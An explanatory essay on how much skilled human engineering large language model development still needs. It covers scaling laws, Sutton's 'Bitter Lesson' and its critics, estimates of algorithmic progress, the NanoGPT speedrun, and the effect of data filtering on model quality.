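# How Much Skilled Engineering AI Development Needs Once the Recipe Is Known

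## The recipe and the claim that scale beats cleverness

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models, and the companies behind them follow much the same recipe, which is to train a simple, general architecture on more data with more compute. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Most parts of the recipe have been public since 2022, and any company with enough money for chips can try to follow it. Researchers disagree about how much skilled human work it takes to follow it well. Some of the best-known people in the field hold that cleverness matters little compared with scale, while others reply that builders need as much cleverness as before but use it on different jobs.

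### How a model is made

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it predicts the next token from the previous ones. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, sometimes more, and their values are random before training.

The standard architecture is the transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of identically structured layers. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the relevant ones. In "the plumber picked up her wrench and wiped it", the list for "it" can take in information from the list for "wrench". A small, ordinary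 neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The design includes no rules of grammar or facts about the world. Almost all the arithmetic is multiplication of large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very fast and for many tokens at once, and this is a major reason the architecture became standard.

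Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token. A program measures the error in the prediction, works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to it, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The resulting model can continue any piece of text but has no particular tendency to be useful. Post-training gives it that tendency by training it further on examples of good answers, on feedback about which of two answers is better, or on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. With checkable tasks, the model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This is called reinforcement learning.

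A rule of thumb gives the bill for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Chinchilla, a model that Google's laboratory DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

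### Forecasting a run before paying for it

A builder can usually afford only one training run at the largest size, which is why *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls it essential to estimate the settings beforehand. The usual way, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes it, is to train many small, cheap models, fit a formula to their errors, and read off the error of a much larger one. Such a formula is a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues, the team that trained Chinchilla, gave it the form that most builders know:

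L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the error added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the error added by training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants (E, A, B, α and β) are estimated by fitting.

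*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the formula to 245 data points from the Chinchilla experiments and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672. With these constants, the formula gives the following results for three possible runs.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
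| Chinchilla's split | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.973 |
| Model four times larger, a quarter of the text | 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.051 | 0.124 | 1.991 |
| Ten times the compute, same proportions | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the removable error. That is expensive, but companies spend the money because the improvement is predictable. The second row uses the same compute as the first but gives a worse result, because the model is too large for the amount of text it has read. The third decimal is not reliable, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also reports that the formula fits the data relatively poorly, and the formula assumes that the model sees each token only once.

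By the same formula, a run with the sensible split from the first two rows would reach the loss of the lopsided one with 54% of the compute, so splitting the budget well is equivalent to having about 1.85 times the chips. Researchers call that number the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson and colleagues introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), for improvements that builders add after the main training. They looked for pairs in which a smaller model with the improvement did about as well as a larger model without it, and compared how much compute each had taken to train.

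*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more general definition. If a new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the performance the old method reaches with C, then f(C) is the gain at C. Making the gain a function of C accounts for improvements that are worth much more in a large run than in a small one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly separates advances that help at any level of compute from those that help only when compute is plentiful. Measuring gains in compute is useful because it allows a direct comparison between better methods and more chips.

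### What the recipe leaves to people

People have to collect and clean the text, decide how much of each kind the model should see, and settle the details of the architecture and many training settings, such as how far to move the parameters at each step. Engineers spread the calculation over thousands of chips, try to keep the chips busy, and keep the run going through weeks of hardware failures. For post-training, people write example answers and build tasks, along with the programs that grade them. Others write tests of how good the finished model is. Throughout, someone has to decide which experiments get to use the chips.

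The word "cleverness" covers at least three skills used in AI development. Invention means creating new methods, such as the transformer. Craft means getting a known method to work well by tuning its settings, optimising its code and finding its bugs. Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, means choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

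Even the scaling law, probably the most mechanical-looking part of the recipe, has required skilled judgement. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI worked out the first such laws for language models in 2020, and their advice favoured very large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they had extrapolated from the early stages of training runs instead of from completed runs, which tilted the answer towards big models trained on too little text. They had misjudged which measurements to trust. By 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question using more than 400 trained models, most large models were badly undertrained. Their corrected ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. Using this ratio also takes judgement, because it only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users will often train a smaller model on far more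 text, since a small model costs less to run.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce one of the three methods Hoffmann's team had used to estimate the law, and found that the published constants did not fit the data. The causes were mistakes of plain craft. The curve-fitting program had stopped too early because the scale for the loss was poorly chosen, and Hoffmann's paper printed rounded constants, which biased the predictions further. The error bars were so narrow that justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 experiments, and the team had probably run fewer than 500. The exponents matter in extrapolation, since a builder with a thousand times more compute would make the model about 22 times larger using the original constants and about 35 times larger using the refitted ones. The harm was limited because the other two methods in Hoffmann's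 paper agreed with the corrected fit.

People were still improving the scaling law in 2026. The law adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, as if the two were unrelated. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one extra exponent to link them. This cuts extrapolation error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 and also lets builders fit the law from only the smallest runs, with up to ten times less compute. Modest inventions like this seldom come up when people argue about scale.

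### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement that scale wins is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton starts from the premise that the price of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Researchers nevertheless plan their projects as if the available compute were fixed. If it were, building in what people know about the subject would be the main way to get a better system, so that is what they do. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project" far more compute becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton thinks the two approaches conflict in practice, though they need not in principle, because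 working on one leaves less time for the other, people grow attached to the approach they have worked on, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that stop it from using more compute.

He gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In Go, researchers made enormous efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge, but success came from search combined with learning by self-play, some 20 years after the chess win. In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, researchers once had their programs look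 for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks have since replaced those methods.

Sutton sees a pattern in these cases. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and satisfies them. In the long run, this stops helping and even holds back progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning.

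Sutton's pattern can be described in terms of compute-equivalent gain, although he does not use the notion. Built-in knowledge has a gain well above 1 when compute is scarce. As compute grows, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, making the knowledge a handicap. Admirers of the argument tend to overlook that it applies only to improvements whose gain shrinks with scale. A better split between parameters and tokens, or faster code, may keep its value however many chips a company buys. If it does, a builder with both the chips and the improvement stays ahead of one with only the chips.

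The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen looked into Sutton's chess example. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined roughly 200 million positions a second, which supports Sutton's claim. But it also judged those positions by about 8,000 features, many of them from expert chess knowledge, including a rule about rooks and pawns that its makers called critically important in one game of the 1997 match. Nielsen therefore counts Deep Blue as a hybrid. A purer example came about two decades later with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses, and says it is only a guess, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. His main complaint is that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no time scale. A claim about the long run is of little use to a company that has to ship a model next year. Sutton writes of a time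 "slightly longer" than a research project, but in Go it was more like 20 years.

The essay also claims less than people often take from it. Sutton argues against building in knowledge of the subject matter, such as openings in chess or phonemes in speech. Inventing general methods, making them run and judging which ones will scale are different skills, and he does not say that anyone can do without them. In his account of speech recognition, the old systems became a waste of effort when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so the change also depended on somebody finding that means. His closing advice is to "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", which leaves researchers to design the meta-methods.

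### Amodei's seven things and Brooks's total cost

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, goes further than Sutton, though he calls his own hypothesis basically the same. He set it out in a 2017 internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and restated it in 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*. He said that "all the cleverness, all the techniques" and the search for new methods don't matter "very much". He thinks only a few things do, and he recalls listing seven: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can "scale to the moon", and two items concerning numerical stability, so that "the big blob of compute flows in this laminar way". He says he has seen little since that conflicts with the hypothesis.

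Only the first of the seven can be had just by buying chips, though the length of training is also mostly a matter of compute. The rest require people's work. Amodei's recollection of OpenAI's early models shows this for data. The company trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, fan fiction as he remembers it, and improvement on that text did not carry over well to other kinds. Broad ability began to appear with GPT-2, for which OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI needed no new theory to make this change, but somebody had to see that the data was too narrow and collect a broader set. Numerical stability is almost entirely a matter of craft. So when Amodei says that cleverness matters little, he seems to mean invention, the first of the three skills, and his list relies on the other two.

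There is also less public evidence that scaling works for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, than for pretraining, the first. When Patel said that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law like the one for pretraining, Amodei answered that Anthropic sees the same steady gains over a wide variety of tasks, and that other companies have published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time. Amodei is in a position to know, but he also runs a company whose plans depend on this being true.

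The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in March 2019, within about a week of the essay. His reply, *A Better Lesson*, discusses the image-recognition networks that Sutton had praised. People designed these networks to use convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in a picture, so that the network need not learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Sutton concedes in his essay that such networks keep the notion of convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", though he treats these as a small remainder of human design.

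Brooks's second example is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network for self-driving cars took for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would notice that the sign is red. A better training set could fix the error, but people would have to assemble the pictures and encode what they want in the labels. Brooks calls this "sleight of hand", because it builds in human knowledge just as much as programming a sense of colour would. He says the same of the work that goes into designing the network, its training regime and the special chips that run it. He wants to count everything a solution requires, including all the human ingenuity.

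Some of Brooks's argument has aged badly. He thought that slowing progress in chips and the rising price of training made the approach unsustainable, but companies responded by spending far more. Later image models often dropped convolution altogether and used an ordinary transformer, given enough pictures to learn from, as Sutton would have expected. Brooks's accounting argument has held up better, but it is incomplete. He shows that human work turns up in new places, but not that there is as much of it as before. One body of text, once collected, serves for translation, programming, legal questions and many other uses, each of which would once have needed its own team of specialists. The new work could be much smaller than the work it replaced, and only measurement can settle that.

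### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton at most partly shares the common view that language models are the lesson's greatest success. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they are clearly a way of using massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, and that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them, which would make language models another case of an approach that relies on human knowledge and loses. In a lecture at MIT the following May, he again treated them as both an example and a counterexample, and said "We just have to see", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He also has a stake in the answer, because he founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the alternative.

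He has spoken more plainly about the work the lesson leaves for researchers. On a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he summed up the lesson again and added: "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." In the MIT lecture he imagined a core architecture of perhaps five pages of code, but he and others have worked for decades on what those pages should contain. When Patel asked him why today's models generalise to new situations as well as they do, he credited people: "Humans did it. The researchers did it." In his view, the training procedure only finds some solution to the problems it is given, and researchers try different designs until they find one that generalises. He also told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

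It is hard to say whether training text counts as "human knowledge" in the 2019 sense. The chess programmers typed their knowledge in by hand. Nobody at an AI company has to know what is in the trillions of tokens, and the people who wrote them did so long ago and for other reasons, so that knowledge takes almost no engineering labour to use. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, still thinks the comparison with games fails for language, because a chess program can generate as many games as training requires, whereas facts and turns of phrase must keep coming from people. She thinks machine-made training text can teach a model the form of a summary but cannot supply its content.

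Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, made a similar point about labour on the Sequoia podcast. He asked who would generate the synthetic data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday, and said that a human expert has to decide which data are good. His interviewer suggested that a builder could decide by training on two datasets and comparing the loss curves. Javed replied that somebody still has to think of the datasets. A score can pick the better of two datasets without an expert, and experts have less to do where scores are easy to obtain and trustworthy. But expertise is still needed to propose the datasets and to judge whether the score is meaningful.

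### Two readings

There are two ways to interpret this. On the first reading, skill becomes unnecessary. Progress comes from compute and data, clever methods at best bring it slightly sooner, and people are left with a shrinking list of chores. *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, puts it bluntly: "AI progress doesn't quite require much of a human signature." On the second reading, skill moves to other tasks, and people who know about data, chips and experiments replace linguists. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a version of this view in which the demand for skill rises and falls. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

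If skill is becoming unnecessary, two teams with the same chips and the same published papers should end up with models of about the same quality, and a laboratory could lose most of its engineers without much harm. If skill has moved instead, teams with equal compute should produce unequal models, and the difference should be traceable to particular jobs. AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by themselves, add a complication that neither Sutton nor Brooks had to deal with in 2019, because a job may still demand skill after an agent has taken it over from people.

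## Choosing the architecture and training settings

A builder first has to choose a design, which will almost certainly be some kind of transformer. The builder must still decide how to represent the order of the tokens, how to keep the model's internal values from growing too large, how large to make the model, and what learning rate to use. If AI development still needs skill, good choices here should measurably reduce the number of chips needed to train an equally good model.

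### How much the methods have improved

The figure most people quote is 22,000. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 came with enough information to use. They fitted the same scaling law that Hoffmann's team had used, with one change. In their version, a parameter and a token are worth more every year:

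N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the fitted yearly rates of improvement. The effective numbers then replace N and D in the law. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. Later papers usually give this figure for 2012 to 2023. The compute that builders used grew about a millionfold over the same years, so adding compute still contributed more than improving methods.

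Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They never saw a gain of even 10,000× between any models in their data, let alone 22,000×. They also attribute to progress any gains that parameter and token counts can't explain, so their method can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cleaner text. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that models with more compute also tend to measure as more efficient, and that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

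### Taking the gain apart

A single growth rate also doesn't show which improvements mattered. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out by running ablations, which are experiments that remove a component to measure its contribution. They took a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

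Most changes gave gains of less than 2×. The largest of these gains, 1.87×, came from rescaling the numbers before each operation in a layer instead of after it. AdamW, an update rule that adapts the step size for each parameter, gave a 1.67× gain over plain gradient descent. A newer way of marking the order of tokens gave 1.44×, and a newer formula inside each layer's small network gave 1.17×. Three popular schedules for changing the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) differed by less than 5%.

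These gains overlap. When the team put back four old components at once, multiplying the individual results predicted a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33×. They also compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7× improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than it did in a Model T, which would make the modern engine look like a bigger advance than it was. A builder who multiplies the gains claimed in separate papers will likewise overestimate the total gain.

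Even with generous allowances for better data and other things the team did not test, the total gain at this scale was about 76×, far short of 22,000×. The team therefore trained transformers ranging from 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs ranging from 1.6 to 20.5 million to see whether the gains grew with model size.

The transformer's gain over the LSTM did grow with scale. The 7.9× figure applies at a loss of 5.3, where both kinds of model still predict text badly. At a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer. In the team's fits, the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. With these exponents, the LSTM needs about 24 times more compute to match the improvement the transformer gets from ten times more. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent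 improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the training run. The four smaller improvements together hardly changed the exponent (0.089 without them, 0.093 with them), so they are worth about the same at any size.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for a typical notable model of 2023, and could account for a total gain of 3,360×. Apart from rounding, it breaks down as follows:

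352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and the factor of 3.7 from a better balance between data and model size. The 2.6 covers everything else they counted, and they had already reduced it to allow for the overlap. Since the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which add. The natural logarithms are 5.86, 1.31 and 0.96, so the transformer gets 72% of the credit, the rebalancing 16% and the rest 12%. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

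One of those two was a real invention. The other corrected a mistake about how to divide a budget.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In the form that Gundlach and colleagues derive from their paper, the advice is:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Under Kaplan's rule, a builder with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that model size and text should grow by about the same factor. The two rules agree at roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the small experiments did not reveal the difference. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.22. The constants that Hoffmann's team published give about 6 billion parameters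 and 370 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.12. A builder using the better split could have reached 2.22 with about 27% of the compute, so Kaplan's rule takes about 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

Later reanalyses traced the error to several choices in Kaplan's experiments. The models were small. The team's count of model size left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, which makes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. The team also gave every run the same length of warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Another team could easily make the same choices, none of which is a conceptual error.

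The 3.7× estimate is rough because it relies on the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found did not fit the data, and assumes that builders followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Hoffmann's afterwards. For many models, nobody outside the company knows whether this is true. Ho and colleagues put the gain at 2× to 4× for the largest models of their time, a range that includes 3.7×.

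### How much weight the decomposition can bear

The experiments were very small. The largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, so the lines have to be extrapolated by a factor of about 65,000 to reach the 2023 budget. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gives a total gain between 485× and 35,860×. The two large changes still account for most of the gain in every version the team tried, so the ranking of the changes is much more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

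The comparison also depends on a single LSTM design with one layer. The team had some reason to choose it, since it beat a two-layer version at every size. They also removed dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and this lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, while many have spent years tuning transformers. Tuning can make a large difference. Plain gradient descent was thought to work very badly on transformers until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap with the usual optimizers. If LSTMs got the same attention, part of the 352× difference might turn out to come from tuning rather than architecture.

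Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large runs but suggest another explanation. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so researchers had reason to look mainly for methods that pay off at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might find other kinds of improvements. We can't tell from the historical record how many of these exist.

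All this makes it hard to give a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, including two for the "entire stack", which covers post-training as well as pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues made one of these, and Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 2024 paper, made the other.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | about 3× |
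| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small runs | Pretraining | 1.5× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, frontier runs | Pretraining | 2.5× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Entire stack | 3.5× |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Entire stack | 10× |

Cunningham and colleagues give the frontier figure. The 3,360× in the current version of the MIT paper works out to about 2.1× a year. Ho and a different group of colleagues returned to the question in December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts many tests on a common scale and finds somewhat higher rates than earlier work.

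Part of the disagreement is about what to count, but a deeper problem is that any single rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of modern transformer every year, each time with more compute. Its methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they do not improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The company has invented nothing in the meantime, so a fast rate of "algorithmic progress" is weak evidence that researchers are having good ideas at that rate.

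### Choosing settings without a full-size trial

Builders choose a learning rate much as they forecast a run, by working with small models and extrapolating. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high can make training collapse. In a typical procedure, the MIT team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, in short runs that used 5% of the normal amount of text. They fitted a parabola to the eight losses and took its lowest point as the best rate for that width. Then they drew a straight line through the best rates on logarithmic axes and read off the rate for any other size. Choosing this one setting took 88 short runs for each architecture.

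In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues found a way to avoid much of this. Their method, μP (maximal update parametrisation), changes the network so that the best learning rate stays the same as the model gets wider. In a wide layer, each output is a sum over many inputs. Optimisers like AdamW change every parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, however wide the layer is, and these small changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the width therefore makes a step change the output about twice as much. μP divides the learning rate of these parameters by the width, and adjusts the starting values and the last layer to match, so that a step has the same effect at any width. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model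 of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model.

μP took a good deal of mathematics to invent and takes a few lines of code to use. It doesn't remove the need for judgement, though. The theory deals with width, and builders also change the depth of the network, the amount of text and the number of examples per step, for which they have to rely more on experiment.

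Small trials can make a bad choice look good or a good one look bad. Kaplan's split of compute between model size and training data was right at the sizes his team tried but wasteful at the sizes companies later built. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers in small enough runs, so a researcher who tested only tiny models might have rejected the transformer. Some tricks also work only near the size at which they were tuned. A careful builder tests a change at several sizes and looks at how its benefit changes. This takes more runs than a single comparison, and someone must still judge how far to trust the trend.

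### Letting a machine search for the design

Much of design consists of trying variants, which a company with spare chips might automate. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google did this in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, presented in 2017. One network generated descriptions of other networks. A program built each of these, trained it to recognise small pictures and measured its accuracy, and the first network learned from the scores to generate better designs. The search tried 12,800 designs on 800 graphics chips. Google researchers later reported that it took 28 days, which makes 22,400 chip-days. The best design it found performed about as well as the best human design of the time.

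Search methods that needed less computing power soon followed, and in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared some of them with picking designs at random. On two standard tests, random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, provided it stopped unpromising candidates early. A year later, *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* reported that many search methods struggled to beat the average randomly drawn design, and that the tricks used in training mattered more than the design itself. People make most of the important choices before a search begins, when they decide which parts it may combine and how, so almost anything it can build will work quite well. This fits the pattern Brooks described, since the human knowledge had gone into the list of permitted parts.

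A later Google search over transformer variants, published in 2021 as *Primer*, did find a simple and useful change, which was to square the output of a function inside each layer. People trying to train a small language model as fast as possible have since adopted it.

### A race on fixed hardware

That race is the NanoGPT speedrun, founded by Keller Jordan. It comes close to measuring ingenuity directly, because nobody can win by buying more chips. Contestants all use a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same collection of web text, and they race to bring a model's loss down to 3.28. According to the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, Jordan chose that target to match AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. All contestants publish their code.

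Karpathy's program set the first record, 45 minutes, in May 2024. The record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds three months later, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it was 86 seconds. A June 2026 social-media post, relayed by Backlist (2026), credits a group called Recursive_SI with 77.34 seconds and gives the previous record as 79.7. Even without Recursive_SI's time, contestants had made training about 34 times faster in two years on the same hardware.

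The research organisation METR (2026) sorted all 77 records up to March 2026, set by 36 contributors, by where the idea came from. The total speedup was 31×. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas that contestants adapted from elsewhere a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the inventions account for about 14% of the speedup. METR also graded how deep each idea was, and the shallow and moderate ones contributed a factor of about 21. In one record, a contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released attention library. A METR researcher did the sorting with the help of an AI model, and such grading is partly a matter of opinion, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

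The speedrun therefore mostly rewards knowing the literature and getting other people's ideas to work together. That takes skill, but mainly from whoever does it first, because the code is public and the next contestant can start from it.

New ideas became more common in the speedrun after participants ran out of existing ones to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. That idea was Muon, an optimiser that evens out each update so that a few directions do not dominate it. METR's accounting undervalues Muon because it includes only the time saved in the speedrun, and the developers of two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted the optimiser.

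The easy gains are also running out. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR estimates the total cost of human effort so far at $250,000. A 34-fold speedup amounts to about 350 successive improvements of 1%, which averages roughly $700 each, so the next one costs more than three times the average.

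The contestants' speedup of 34× in two years looks much faster than any pretraining rate in the table because they began with a design close to that of 2019 and spent the first months catching up. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the MIT paper, spreads the gain over the years since 2019 and gets about 1.6× a year, close to the MIT team's rate for small runs. Nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer calculations. Jordan has warned that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models, although the gains looked only slightly smaller in a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

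### What published code saves the next builder

OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024, and in January 2026 he reported beating its score in about three hours for $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

Cheaper chips account for about 10× of the fall to $672, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. About 3× comes from needing fewer calculations, thanks to better text and less rereading of the same text, and the remaining factor of a little over 2 comes from faster software and better use of the chips. These estimates are rough because OpenAI never published full details of the original run.

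Copying contributed a lot to the further fall to $73. Karpathy said many of the latest improvements in nanochat, his public program for training small models, came from the speedrun's code. Many of the speedrun's later tricks had never appeared in a paper, so without the code another builder would have had to rediscover them. The code also records details papers tend to leave out, such as the exact learning rates and the order in which to change them.

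Copying still takes some judgement. The nanochat project accepts a change only if it works across models of different depths, which excludes changes tuned to a single size, according to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify. But checking a change that somebody else has found is far less work than finding it, and a newcomer can start by downloading the result of $250,000 worth of effort. Large companies keep their best methods private, so a newcomer can't copy the designs used in the largest models in the same way.

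## Preparing data, training tasks and tests

The scaling law measures text only by D, the number of tokens. But its constants hold only for the kind of text used to fit them, and two collections of equal size can produce models of very different quality. A builder therefore can't simply buy more data the way they would buy more chips. For post-training, much of the material has to be made.

### From web pages to training text

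Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Builders extract the text, remove duplicates, filter out low-quality pages, mix in other sources and sometimes add text written by a model. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how much most of these steps matter. They assembled 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and ran 416 experiments with different training sets. At each of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they kept the architecture, training settings and compute the same, so only the data varied. The scores below are averages over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

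| Decision | Weaker choice | Stronger choice | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to extract the text | Common Crawl's own extracted text: 20.7 | A separate extraction program: 24.5 | 1.4 billion |
| How to pick the best pages | By the links between pages: 26.1 | With a small classifier: 30.2 | 1.4 billion |
| What the classifier learns to prefer | Wikipedia: 35.7 | Instructions and simple explanations: 41.0 | 6.9 billion |
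| How many pages to keep | Top 20%: 38.7 | Top 10%: 41.0 | 6.9 billion |
| Whether to add books, code and Wikipedia to the best web text | Yes: 29.9 | No: 31.1 | 1.4 billion |

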